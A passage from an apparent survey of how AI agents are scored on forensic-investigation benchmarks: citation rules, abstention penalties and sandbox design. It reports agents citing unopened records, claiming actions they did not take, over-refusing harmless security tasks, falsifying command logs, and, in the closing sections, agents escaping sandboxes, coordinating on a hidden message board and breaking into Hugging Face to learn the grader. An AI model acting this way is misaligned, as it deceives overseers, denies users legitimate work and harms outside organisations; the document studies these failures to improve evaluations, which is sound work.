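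The main score is the share of reference movements the agent finds, counting a movement only if the agent retrieved every record it cited for that movement. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% in Claude Code. GPT-5.5 scored 47% in Codex and 75% in the researchers' own harness.

Claude Code's low score comes almost entirely from the rule that a citation counts only if the agent retrieved the record. In 29 of its 31 runs, it cited records it had not retrieved, although the instructions for every task prohibited this. It had seen most of these records as entries in a list of transactions but had never opened them. Counting these citations raises its recall from 10% to 54%, ahead of Codex, whose 31 runs contained only three such citations.

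The benchmark's second measure, fidelity, is the share of reported operations that the program accepts as valid, normally regardless of what the agent retrieved. Claude Code scored 95%, almost as high as the others. If agents get credit only for operations whose records they had retrieved, Claude Code's fidelity falls to 23%, while Codex and the researchers' harness stay at 98%.

Most of Claude Code's citations do establish its claims, so its strict score of 10% is much too harsh if that is the only test. But the agent had not read the evidence it needed to know that they did. Yu and colleagues suggest that it may have filled in the contents from what it learned in training. The case material left out the names of the exchange and of the group blamed for the theft, yet Claude Code named the incident in 21 of 31 transcripts. It could not do this with a new theft, so the strict score is probably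 the better guide to how it would do on one. A benchmark should publish both scores, since the gap between them shows how often an agent relied on records it had not opened.

The best recall, 88%, came from a conventional program that followed outgoing payments in a fixed order without a language model. The agents were better at recognising where the evidence ends. When stolen money reaches a custodial service, whose internal records are not public, the ledger can't show which later payments still belong to the thief. At services the task had not disclosed, the researchers' harness stopped 89% of the time, while the conventional program always continued until its queries ran out. These results come from a single theft, which was public before the developers trained these models.

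### Complete findings and unsupported claims

A report can contain everything it should and still be unreliable because it adds unsupported claims. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) had three models (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 235B) write reports on the contents of two Android phones. The models had no tools and received all the evidence in the prompt, so a failed search can't explain an unsupported claim.

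The researchers split the six reports into 612 claims and compared each with the evidence. They found 424 supported and 163 unsupported. Four claims contradicted the evidence, four were overstated or incomplete, and 17 had no factual content to check. Two rounds of labelling agreed on 494 of the 612 claims, and the researchers settled the other 118.

The first phone's data came from a public dataset, and the expected report contained 27 facts. All three models reported all 27, so a grader that measured only recall would have given each of them 100%. Yet 125 of the 547 claims in their reports were unsupported. Gemini gave valid citations for 168 of the 189 claims that needed them, Qwen for 145 of 189, and Llama for none of 135.

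The second phone tested whether the models would report findings when there were none to report. Its 65 evidence entries were technical and contextual records, and the researchers had decided beforehand that none justified a reportable finding. A timestamp or a file name, for instance, doesn't by itself show who used a phone or why. The models still made 65 claims, of which 38 were unsupported, one contradicted the evidence and one was overstated. Eight were supported, presumably because they described the records without drawing a conclusion from them. The other 17, all from Llama, had no factual content, so the total of 65 somewhat exaggerates the problem. Llama, the smallest of the three models, made only three unsupported claims, compared with 15 for Gemini and 20 for Qwen.

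The study has one report per model and phone, so it can't show how often current agents would make such mistakes. It does show that giving these models all the evidence and telling them to stay within it is not enough to prevent them.

A report can cite real evidence and still reach a wrong conclusion. *LODESTONE* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that links events on a computer to sentences in published descriptions of attacks, and its reports cite both. When all the activity was innocent, 15 of the system's 44 reports (34%) described an attack. General-purpose agents described one in 36% to 86% of the reports they produced. A backup program, for example, may closely match a description of data theft because it reads a file and then opens a connection.

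APTInvestBench can miss the same kind of error. Its main score tests whether the report's citations include sufficient records, not whether the sentence citing them is correct. In one report, MiniMax-M3 wrote that network connections had occurred every ten minutes, but cited two that were 75 minutes apart. An LLM judge or a person still has to check whether the report interprets its evidence correctly.

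### Sound reasoning in the wrong format

One objection to strict citation rules is that an agent may fully understand an attack but lose credit for putting an identifier in the wrong place or writing it in the wrong format.

Llama's score of zero for citations is a poor measure of its findings, since 85 of its 142 claims about the first phone were supported. Das and colleagues point out that an invalid citation can refer to a real piece of evidence by the wrong identifier, which is a much smaller fault than citing evidence that doesn't exist. They don't say how many of Llama's failures were of each kind.

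Human reviewers confirmed 115 cases in which agents worked out a flag by reasoning, but Milner and colleagues give these no credit in their strict scores because the logs show no executed attack. These cases account for about two-fifths of the fall in the scores. Withholding credit is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether agents can carry out attacks, but not all the lost points were due to cheating or luck.

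APTInvestBench counts only citations attached to a reported action. GPT-6 Astra lost credit for one action in the APT27 case because it cited a necessary record in the description of a program instead. To test how much this rule matters, Wang and colleagues also counted citations elsewhere in the reports, except in parts listed as hypotheses. Coverage rose by only 0.8 to 1.9 percentage points for the four harnesses they compared.

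Under a far more lenient rule, which requires only one related record, GPT-5.5's score rose from 41.4% to 50.7%, while the four older MiniMax models still scored no more than 14.7%. Most of the missing evidence was left out entirely, rather than cited in the wrong place or incompletely. GPT-6 Astra failed to cite sufficient evidence for 76 actions that it could have proved from its search results, and for 80% of those, its report attached no relevant record to any action. Format therefore explains only a small part of the low scores in this benchmark.

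A better objection is that the rules may be too narrow. Astra's other two losses in the APT27 case each depended on a record of a program closing. Many human investigators would probably leave that out of a report, and the agent wasn't told which actions the benchmark would count. The lists of sufficient records can also be incomplete. Wang and colleagues reviewed 17 reports that mentioned a particular action and found that six supported the observed activity with records outside the registered rule. *DiagChain* (2026), another benchmark of attack reconstruction, has a similar limit. Its reference answers cite 1,533 pieces of evidence, but according to its appendix the other 11,300 are not necessarily benign, so an agent that cites one of them may be right.

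Purely formal mistakes are easy to prevent. APTInvestBench gives the agent a tool that checks the layout of its report and rejects identifiers that its searches never returned, so the agent can correct these mistakes before submitting. Yu and colleagues built a similar pre-submission check into their own harness, but it does not seem to have been available to Claude Code. A warning about unopened records might have helped Claude Code a lot, because it had used only 16% of its query allowance on average and could have opened many of the records it cited.

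## Scoring abstentions and refusals

A score of zero can cover four different outcomes. The agent may have given a wrong answer, or it may have abstained, meaning it said that the evidence does not settle the question. It may have refused because the task looked harmful, or the provider's safeguards may have blocked its request. Or the run may have crashed or used up its budget before the agent answered.

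SIABENCH's average counts only correct answers, so it does not distinguish between wrong answers, abstentions, refusals and crashes, which affect responders differently. A wrong answer can send responders to the wrong machine, but after an abstention, they know to look for more evidence. After a refusal, they may need another model or an approved account, and after a crash, it may be enough to start again.

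### Why guessing pays

Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing. An agent that is 10% sure of an answer gains a tenth of a point on average by giving it and nothing by abstaining, so it should always guess if it wants the highest score. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, gives the example of MMLU, a widely used test with four options per question. A model that picks at random scores 25%, and one that always answers "I don't know" scores zero. Developers who use such scores to choose between versions of a model will tend to keep the version that guesses.

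The usual remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −*L*, where *L* is the penalty. If the agent's answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

This is above zero only if

*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*).

With a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only if the agent is more than 50% confident. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9.

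*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) starts from the threshold instead. It proposes telling the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at *t*/(1 − *t*), which is the same rule. The paper wants the threshold in the instructions because how cautious a model should be depends on the penalty. Without it, a low score might mean only that the model answered at a different confidence threshold from the one the scoring assumed.

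### A worked example

Suppose two agents face the same 100 questions. Agent A answers all of them and gets 60 right. Agent B abstains on 30 and gets 56 of the other 70 right.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60 | 56 |
| Wrong | 40 | 14 |
| Abstained | 0 | 30 |
| Coverage (share of questions answered) | 100% | 70% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 60% | 80% |
| Score with no penalty | 60 | 56 |
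| Score with *L* = 1 | 20 | 42 |
| Score with *L* = 3 | −60 | 14 |

A leads on plain accuracy, but B leads by 42 points to 20 when each wrong answer loses one point. A has four more right answers than B and 26 more wrong ones, so it stays ahead only if the penalty for a wrong answer is below 4/26, or about 0.15 points, which few investigators would consider enough for a false finding.

Accuracy on attempted questions would be misleading without coverage, because an agent could reach 100% by answering one easy question and skipping the rest. With both figures, a reader can work out the score for any penalty. An agent scores worse than one that never answers when its accuracy on attempted questions is below *L*/(1 + *L*), so A's score drops below zero at a penalty of 1.5 and B's at a penalty of 4.

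The penalty can change a ranking considerably. Ravikumar applied the rule to published results of eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. GPT-4o came second on accuracy but sixth with a penalty of 1, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which had attempted only a quarter of the questions. OpenAI's o1-preview came first with a penalty of 1 but fifth with a penalty of 2. Ravikumar recommends publishing scores for a range of penalties. This suits forensics, where naming an innocent employee as a thief does far more harm than naming the wrong version of a web server.

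Penalizing wrong answers doesn't remove every incentive to guess. In CFA-Bench, where 15 of the 20 attacks succeeded, an agent that always reported success would score 15 − 5 = 10 points with a 1-point penalty, and its score would stay above zero for any penalty below 3 points.

The rule also can't show whether an agent abstains on the right questions. B's lead may come partly from better answers rather than better judgment about when to answer. One test is to have the agent state a probability with each answer and compute the Brier score, the average squared difference between that probability and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). An answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.01 if right and 0.81 if wrong, so lower is better. Ravikumar warns that these scores are strictly comparable only between models with the same coverage, because a model that answers only easy questions will look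 better calibrated.

### When "undetermined" is the right answer

An agent may abstain because it doesn't know the answer or because the evidence doesn't contain it. For example, the firewall logs may have expired, or the intruder may have deleted the only record of what was copied. When the evidence doesn't contain the answer, a statement that it can't be determined is the correct finding and should earn full credit.

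Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) built the Nautil dataset around this decision in *Not Until the Evidence Says So*. None of its 731 cases was chosen for being a cyberattack. Official reports on aircraft, rail and ship accidents, chemical accidents and vehicle defects supplied 412 of them, and the other 319 are incidents on a large internet company's servers.

The agent gets a short description of the case, a question about the cause, a few pieces of evidence and an index of the rest. A typical case has 115 pieces of evidence. The agent can request up to 12 at a time over at most 15 turns. It must then either close the case with a conclusion that cites the evidence, or leave it open and name what is missing. Which of these is correct depends on the official report.

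In one case, a small aircraft twice failed to climb, then took off a third time and hit trees. A test after the accident showed low pressure in one of the engine's cylinders, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. An untrained small model, Qwen3.5-9B, treated the test result as proof of an engine failure and closed the case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the reason for the low pressure could not be determined, but closed the case anyway.

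Gemini identified the reference cause in 84% of the test cases. The main LLM judge, GPT-6 Sol, found that Gemini also overstated its evidence in 91% of the cases, presenting as established what the evidence only suggested. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers and found overstatement in 55%. The share of answers with the right cause and no overstatement was only 9% according to GPT-6 Sol and 42% according to Claude.

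The decision to close a case is easier to grade, because a program can compare it with the official finding. The table's first two columns of figures cover 64 test cases from official reports, 23 with a known cause and 41 without. The third column, balanced accuracy, averages the first two so that a model can't score well by always making the same decision. All figures are percentages.

| System | Closed when the cause was known | Left open when it was not | Balanced accuracy | Closed after losing other evidence | Closed after losing key evidence |
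|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100 | 59 | 79 | 100 | 93 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 78 | 85 | 82 | 83 | 35 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 81 | 19 | 50 | 93 | 87 |
| The same, trained on example investigations | 45 | 94 | 69 | 52 | 26 |
| The same, then rewarded for correct decisions | 81 | 85 | 83 | 77 | 61 |
| Rule that looks only at the source | 78 | 88 | 83 | – | – |

The last row shows how misleading such results can be, because a rule that uses none of the evidence matches the best model. Transport and chemical-safety boards usually found a cause, while US aviation reports on smaller accidents and vehicle-defect investigations usually did not. The rule closes every case from the boards and leaves all the others open, and it is right on 18 of the 23 cases with a known cause and 36 of the 41 without.

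Bi and colleagues check for this shortcut by also computing balanced accuracy within each source, where the rule scores exactly 50%. Gemini scores 77% and the best small model 74%. These figures are uncertain because two of the three sources have only two or three cases with a known cause.

The last two columns come from a more direct test. For 23 cases, the researchers removed the key evidence, meaning the items that supported the conclusion. They also made a control version of each case by removing the same number of other items, so that the amount of missing evidence could not explain the result. Gemini still closed 93% of the cases without the key evidence, compared with 100% of the controls. GPT-6 Sol's rate fell from 83% to 35%, but it had an advantage because the researchers used its own citations to define the key evidence. Some cases may also have contained enough other evidence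 to close them.

APTInvestBench has a similar pair of conditions for cyberattacks, targeted and harmless deletions, which could show whether an agent stops asserting that an action happened once the proof is gone.

The server incidents are the part of Nautil closest to forensics, but also the least reliable. They have no official reports, so Bi and colleagues used GPT-6 Sol's decisions as the answer key and left these cases out of the main results. When they ran GPT-6 Sol again under the same conditions as the other models, it closed only five of the 39 test incidents that should have been closed according to that key.

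An agent that leaves a case open should also name the specific evidence it lacks. An investigator can act on a note that the firewall log for one night is missing, but can do little with a general statement that more evidence is needed. The small model trained on example investigations named specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open.

### Testing both sides of the decision

If a benchmark contains only unanswerable questions, a model can get a perfect score by always abstaining. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using pairs of tasks that are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead with the second. In one pair, the first task is to confirm that a legal document is the approved 2024 version and write a briefing from it. In the second, the file is dated 2024 but the official register lists 2025, so the agent should stop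 and report the conflict.

AgentAbstain has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The tasks are general office and computing work, not forensics, though half require only a report, a check or an analysis. An agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and declines or asks for clarification on the second. An agent that always acts or always abstains scores zero, and one that decides at random is expected to score at most 25%.

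The 17 models made the right decision on 80.6% of the tasks where they should act and 59.1% of those where they should abstain. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed the most pairs, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 passed 59.4%. Gemini was right on 90.5% of the tasks where it should act and 65.4% of those where it should abstain, while Opus was right on 76.5% and 79.0%. Someone who wants an agent to examine evidence unsupervised might prefer Opus because it was better at abstaining, but the combined score doesn't show that difference.

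Models did worst when sources contradicted each other, passing 28% of those pairs on average, compared with 67% when they lacked a necessary tool. The low score is worrying for forensics, where an intruder may have changed the timestamps in one log but not in another. However, each model attempted each task only once, and newer models may do better.

Liu and colleagues also separate the ways an agent can fail to abstain. In 19.7% of the runs that called for abstention, the agent went ahead without objecting. In another 17.8%, it took no harmful action but never explained that there was a problem. In 2.6%, it took the action and then claimed that it hadn't. A forensic agent would fail in this last way if it deleted a file and reported that it had left the disk untouched, so graders need to check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

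Large amounts of technical-looking material may make models less likely to abstain. Aggarwal (2026), in *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act*, asked 12 models to predict things such as whether a share price would rise, with the option to decline. They made a prediction in 6.5% of cases when they saw only the question and in 54.0% when they also saw a panel of market indicators. In a related experiment, a panel of invented figures had almost the same effect as a real one (36.8% against 37.6%). A system log differs in that it may contain the answer, but the experiment is a reason to test agents on long logs that don't contain it.

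Aggarwal also found a flaw in the project's own scoring. The plan set a target score of +42 for a trained model, but on the final set of 216 unanswerable and 72 answerable questions, an agent that declined every question would have scored +50. A benchmark can guard against this by publishing the scores of two hypothetical agents, one that always abstains and one that never does.

### Machines that nobody has shown to be clean

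An abstention can also be right when the answer key lists a different answer. In *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) studied 43 Windows memory dumps, 25 labelled as infected and 18 as clean according to the folders they were stored in. A simple set of forensic rules raised warnings about all 18 machines labelled clean. Across 15 matched pairs, the machines labelled clean averaged slightly more signs of injected code (code that one program places in another's memory) than those labelled infected, 11.7 against 10.9.

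Chudasama and colleagues conclude only that the label "benign" is unverified, not that the machines carrying it were infected. Security software, like malware, injects code, and copying the memory of a running machine can produce contradictions that look suspicious. They propose that datasets record each machine as confirmed clean, confirmed compromised, disputed by experts or unchecked. With only two labels, an agent that correctly reports that it can't tell would lose credit.

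The tested systems were trained classifiers, not language-model agents, but the results show the drawbacks abstention can have. One classifier gave a verdict on 41 of the 43 dumps, and 22 of those verdicts matched the labels. Its accuracy is 53.7% on the dumps it attempted and 51.2% if its two abstentions count as errors. A second system, which combined several scores, gave no verdict on any of the 43 dumps and sent 42 of them (97.7%) to a human analyst.

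With a penalty of 1, the classifier would score 22 − 19 = 3 points and the second system zero. With a penalty of 2, the second system would win, although it had saved the analyst no work. Chudasama and colleagues therefore report the share of cases sent to an analyst as a drawback. When they switched off the system's checks for uncertainty, it still sent 95.3% of the dumps for review. The underlying scores could not separate the two groups, so excessive caution in those checks was not the main cause.

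### Refusals and blocked requests

A model may refuse to examine a malicious program because the request resembles an attacker's, even though it could easily have identified the program. Because such refusals reveal nothing about the evidence, Ravikumar excludes them from the abstention rule and leaves them to separate safety tests.

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, June 2026) proposes that a model should examine the system it would be working on before deciding whether to refuse. Under this framework, agents should always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, and always help with obvious exercises, such as capture-the-flag servers. For all other targets, the decision depends on the context. The framework covers attacks on websites, so it doesn't set rules for forensic work, but its scoring method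 is useful there too.

They measure an agent's practical value as

utility = *P* × (1 − *R*),

where *P* is the share of tasks it can complete and *R* is the share it refuses. On simple practice servers that appeared under real web addresses, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85%. Their utility was 74% and 13%, which implies that both could complete roughly 85% of the tasks. Almost the whole difference came from refusals. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task and had a utility of zero, although these servers were harmless.

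The formula is an approximation. Jones and colleagues measured *P* and *R* in separate set-ups, and multiplying them assumes that a model is as good at the tasks it refuses as at those it accepts.

A low refusal rate also doesn't show good judgment. Six of the eight models refused at most 5% of the time when the tasks involved real websites in the sensitive sectors, where the framework calls for refusal. A model examined the target and then refused in only 18 of 800 runs. The models' decisions depended much more on how a request was presented than on what the target was. A model that agrees to investigate a break-in may therefore be just as likely to help carry one out.

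Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest average score in SecRespond, 72.4%, but that average excluded the server that Opus refused to investigate. Counting that server as zero would have lowered the average to 65.2%, below those of at least four other models. SecRespond could have published both averages, since the higher one better estimates how well Opus investigates when it agrees to, and the lower one better estimates the average result a user with ten such servers would have received.

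In MessageBoardAuditBench, an older model took over when Claude Opus 5 declined to continue. The user still gets a report, but the score then reflects both models' work, so it can't show how well either would have done alone.

The provider's safeguards further complicate the comparison because they can vary by customer. *SCARVA* (Barsch, Nogueira and colleagues, 2026) had agents judge whether a known flaw in a software library endangered the program that used it. The researchers' Anthropic account belonged to a programme that gives verified security researchers more freedom, but they had no equivalent approval from OpenAI. In a sample of 72 assessments by commercial models, safeguards flagged seven, all by OpenAI models.

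Safeguards flagged about 10% of assessments overall, but they flagged a third of GPT-5.6 Terra's 12 assessments and a quarter of GPT-5.6 Sol's, with each model in the sample assessed 12 times. A team with an approved OpenAI account might have seen none of these blocks. A benchmark should therefore report the account type along with the model's name, and count blocked requests separately for each model.

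### One verdict for three kinds of case

SCARVA also shows how much can depend on how uncertain verdicts are scored. Its agents can answer that a program is "affected" by the flaw, "not affected" or "potentially affected". They should choose the last when the evidence is insufficient, but the answer key has only the first two. Barsch and colleagues define three ways to convert "potentially affected" verdicts: count them as "affected", count them as "not affected" or leave those cases out.

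In their main results, Barsch and colleagues count an unsure answer as "affected", because a cautious analyst would act on a suspected threat. An unsure agent therefore gets full credit if the program is affected and none if it isn't. This partly explains why GPT-5.6 Luna, working alone, was right on only 9.3% of the programs whose library had no known flaw. They report that most agents either hedged on these cases or reported a flaw that didn't exist. Hedging on these cases lowers the score as much as a false finding does.

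The opposite mistake is to treat missing evidence as proof that nothing happened. Agents did this in 37 of the 96 manually reviewed assessments, and the agent tested for CyberSleuth did too. A verdict of "insufficient evidence" helps only if the agent uses it and the grader does not merge it with another verdict.

### Runs that never produced an answer

If a run fails because the provider's server failed, it is reasonable to repeat it, since the model didn't cause the failure. Barsch and colleagues discard and repeat assessments that fail for technical reasons. Runs that exhaust their turns or memory should normally count as failures, because managing a limited budget is part of the agent's task. They should be reported separately from other failures, since a larger budget might have changed the result.

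Aggarwal gives an unusually clear rule. Failed calls are dropped because they gave no answer. Answers the software can't read stay in the total and count as no prediction. In the main experiment on other subjects, eight of 3,456 calls failed, too few to matter. In one older experiment, 20.7% failed, which could distort the result if long or difficult cases failed more often.

The software that reads the answers can matter even more. Aggarwal tried a strict version that accepted only one label for the decision and another that also accepted close variants. In some groups of answers, the two versions' results differed by 100 percentage points. Anyone using only the strict version would have mistaken a formatting habit for a pattern in the decisions.

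Bi and colleagues had a similar problem with Abstain-R1, a small model trained to abstain on single questions. It ended 44% of its Nautil investigations without giving a verdict, and these counted as wrong whichever verdict was correct. Its balanced accuracy was 28%, far below the 50% expected by chance. This score mainly reflects how often the model failed to finish a long investigation, so it is a poor measure of how well the model would judge the evidence if it did finish.

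### What the forensic benchmarks reward

The forensic benchmarks differ in how much credit they give an agent for declining to answer and how much they deduct for a false claim. This table compares the scoring rules for their main measures.

| Benchmark | If the agent holds back | If it makes a false or unsupported claim |
|---|---|---|
| DFIR-Metric (capture-the-flag part) | A skipped question costs nothing | It loses points |
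| ABF-Bench | A separate measure shows whether it stops where the public evidence ends | Its fidelity falls, but not its recall |
| APTInvestBench | Actions that the logs can't establish don't count | It earns nothing and loses nothing |
| SIABENCH | It earns nothing | It earns nothing and loses nothing |
| CFA-Bench | It earns nothing | It earns nothing and loses nothing |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | Abstaining earns nothing in itself | It loses nothing and may earn partial credit |

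DFIR-Metric comes closest to the penalty rule. ABF-Bench and APTInvestBench have rules for evidence that is missing from the record, but neither gives a point for saying that something is undetermined. In APTInvestBench, an agent that labels a theory as a hypothesis gets the same main score as one that asserts it without proof.

The main scores of SIABENCH, CFA-Bench and ExCyTIn-Bench are silent on abstention, so a guess can only help, even on SIABENCH's more open questions.

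SIR-Bench's rule for missing evidence is to assume by default that nothing happened, which favours dismissing the alert. The judge treats an undecided agent much like one that dismisses the alert, which is the right answer for a false alarm and the wrong one for a real attack.

The penalty rule is harder to apply to written reports, because an agent can be certain about one event and unsure about the next. Ravikumar limits the rule to questions with separate answers and leaves long reports as an open problem. A grader could apply it to each claim, but would first have to decide what counts as one claim. Otherwise an agent could split a safe finding into ten sentences to offset the penalty for a false accusation.

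For question-based benchmarks, researchers can easily fix much of this without new tests by publishing how many answers were right, wrong, withheld, refused and cut short. Readers can then apply the penalty that fits their own work.

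## Isolating the agent and protecting the evidence

In a forensic benchmark, a sandbox has to protect outside systems from the agent, keep it from seeing the answers and prevent it from changing the evidence. Doing one of these jobs well doesn't guarantee the others. For example, closing the network doesn't stop the agent from reading an answer key left in a folder it can open.

Outside systems need protection even when the task is purely defensive. Some evidence contains live malware, which may contact its operator if the agent runs it on a connected machine. Agents may also look for help online. In one case, agents took over DseWiki to trade answers to a test.

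Agents can find leaked answers online or in the test environment itself. In 2025 CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched the logs of its own evaluations for cheating. It found four Cybench solutions, three by GPT-5 and one by o3, that the models had reached by finding the flag or a walkthrough online. Agents also discovered a flag that someone had left in a configuration file by mistake, which no network control could have prevented. CAISI's companion page, *Background*, cites a larger effect, a drop of about 15% in models' performance when the evaluation company Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, which hosts many benchmarks.

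If an agent alters the evidence, for example by deleting a file or changing a timestamp, it may later mistake its own traces for the intruder's. Investigators guard against this by working on a copy. They also calculate a hash of the original, a short code that changes if any of the data changes. Comparing the hash before and after an investigation shows whether the evidence is still intact.

### What each measure costs

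Researchers usually run the agent in a container or a virtual machine. Containers start quickly and need little memory, but they share the core of the host's operating system, so a flaw there can expose the host. A virtual machine runs its own operating system and is harder to escape, but it takes more computing power. *FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests software setup rather than forensics, but it documents its isolation unusually well. Each attempt gets its own containers, which are removed afterwards. The researchers say this isolation is meant to stop accidental and opportunistic access, so a determined agent might get through.

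Even a secure virtual machine does little to protect outside systems if the agent has open internet access. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cyberattack exercises 122 times in virtual machines, and no agent tried to break out of one. But the institute had allowed internet access so that the agents could download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* describes ten runs in which agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human reviewer stopped it.

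Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 runs. In six of them, Claude models reached the internet and gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions said that the environment was a simulation without internet access, so the models mostly treated what they found as part of the exercise. A misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the connection open without Anthropic's knowledge. Trying to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox before the first run would probably have revealed the open connection.

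Closing the network makes the work less realistic, because human investigators constantly install tools and look things up. SIABENCH's agents could install tools, and CyberSleuth's could search the web. Researchers can install the tools in advance and supply a saved copy of reference material, but their choices may hint at what the evidence contains. For example, an agent that finds a program for analysing phone backups can guess that the evidence includes a phone backup.

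As a compromise, Ding and colleagues filter network access, letting agents reach only approved sources of software packages through a gateway that logs every request. An approved list can still include sites that hold answers. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence*, the Chinese model Kimi K3 fetched benchmark answers from GitHub, a code-sharing site that its list allowed. Package sources can also contain answers. In a programming test, CAISI allowed internet access so that agents could install what they needed, and o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix.

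Making the evidence read-only, like the disk copies in SecRespond, restricts an agent less than replacing the command line with a fixed list of tools. Some forensic tools need to write to a disk, and investigators sometimes start up a copy of a machine to see what it does, but a benchmark can allow both by giving the agent a second, disposable copy. With a fixed list of tools, the agent may be unable to read an unusual file format because that requires a script nobody thought to include.

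Hidden grading data and the grader must both stay outside the agent's environment. Ding and colleagues collect only the files the agent was asked to produce, delete everything else and grade those files in a fresh environment. A forensic benchmark can do the same with the agent's report. The drawback is that the agent has no information about what will count toward its score, and GPT-6 Astra lost some credit in the APT27 case for this reason.

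Keeping complete logs doesn't make a benchmark less realistic, but someone has to read them. CAISI warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating and recommends using AI tools to search the remaining logs.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to obtain a flag. Some agents escaped their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had never intended to release.

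OpenAI (2026) at first described the test environment as highly isolated. The agents had no direct internet access, and each was supposed to work alone. But they could all use an internal service that supplied software packages. They left each other messages there and used a previously unknown flaw to reach the internet.

There were warnings as early as May, when agents began leaving messages during training, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). An internal team noticed both the messages and the internet access late that month. On 4 July, heavy use by the agents brought the service down. The security team rebuilt it, which also erased the messages, but those leading the response didn't know about the message board. The evaluations resumed, and by 8 July the agents had a new message board.

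METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the following days with a researcher from Redwood Research. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the new message board. The agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to take part.

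Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and made the intrusion public three days later, without knowing who was behind it. Meanwhile, the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI stopped the evaluation after a security alert on 19 July and connected its agents to the break-in the next day.

METR concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face primarily to learn how the grader worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had already used the benchmark's public code to work out the correct flags. But the ExploitGym paper had led them to believe that the grader would also check whether they had used the intended flaw, and would reject a flag obtained any other way.

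OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check. It would have accepted the flags the agents already had, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

OpenAI first said that the agents were after test solutions, and in its August account it still calls looking up solutions a primary driver. METR's explanation better fits the fact that most of the agents already had the right flag. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood researcher, notes in a summary of the same title that some agents did want solutions to their own tasks, while others wanted credentials or shared infrastructure. The evidence for these motives is the agents' written reasoning in about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and analysed most of this material with GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, though Greenblatt puts its share of the activity at only about 5%.

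Unsolvable tasks made the problem worse. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from that group. In *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident*, the blogger abstatisticalconsulting reports an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 60% to 70% of the tasks are solvable in the standard set-up. That would leave about 270 to 360 unsolvable tasks, well over the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. OpenAI may have used an easier set-up, and some of its models' earlier correct answers may have come from unintended solutions.

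OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task and stopping. Forensic benchmarks could similarly give agents credit for abstaining when justified, which might make evaluations safer and fairer.

The incident is a reason not to rely on isolation alone. OpenAI had tested the sandbox beforehand, but the agents got through it by combining previously unknown flaws. Monitoring during the run could have limited the damage. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. However, it improved those monitors using lessons from the incident, so the earlier version might have done worse.

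Scores also call for caution, because a grader that checked only the flags would have counted the agents' cheating as success. Even the logs were not fully reliable. METR found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set, in which agents had falsified the recorded result of a command. The cases it found were small tests, but it could not rule out others that were better hidden. Forensic benchmarks that give credit only for records the agent retrieved depend on an accurate log, so the software that writes the log should run where the agent can't reach it.

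A typical forensic benchmark carries less risk than ExploitGym, where agents had instructions to exploit software and OpenAI's usual safeguards were off. In later tests, OpenAI found that its standard ChatGPT harness and instructions could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Still, an agent trying to get a high score has the same incentive to investigate the grader in any benchmark.

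### Find Evil

The SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tested how well entries protected evidence in a 2026 competition called Find Evil. Entrants built harnesses that let an existing language model investigate a compromised system on its own. According to the institute's *SANS Names the Five Winners of Find Evil!* (2026), 291 teams submitted working code, and 123 entries qualified for judging. Ninety practising incident responders carried out 1,775 evaluations, about 14 per entry.

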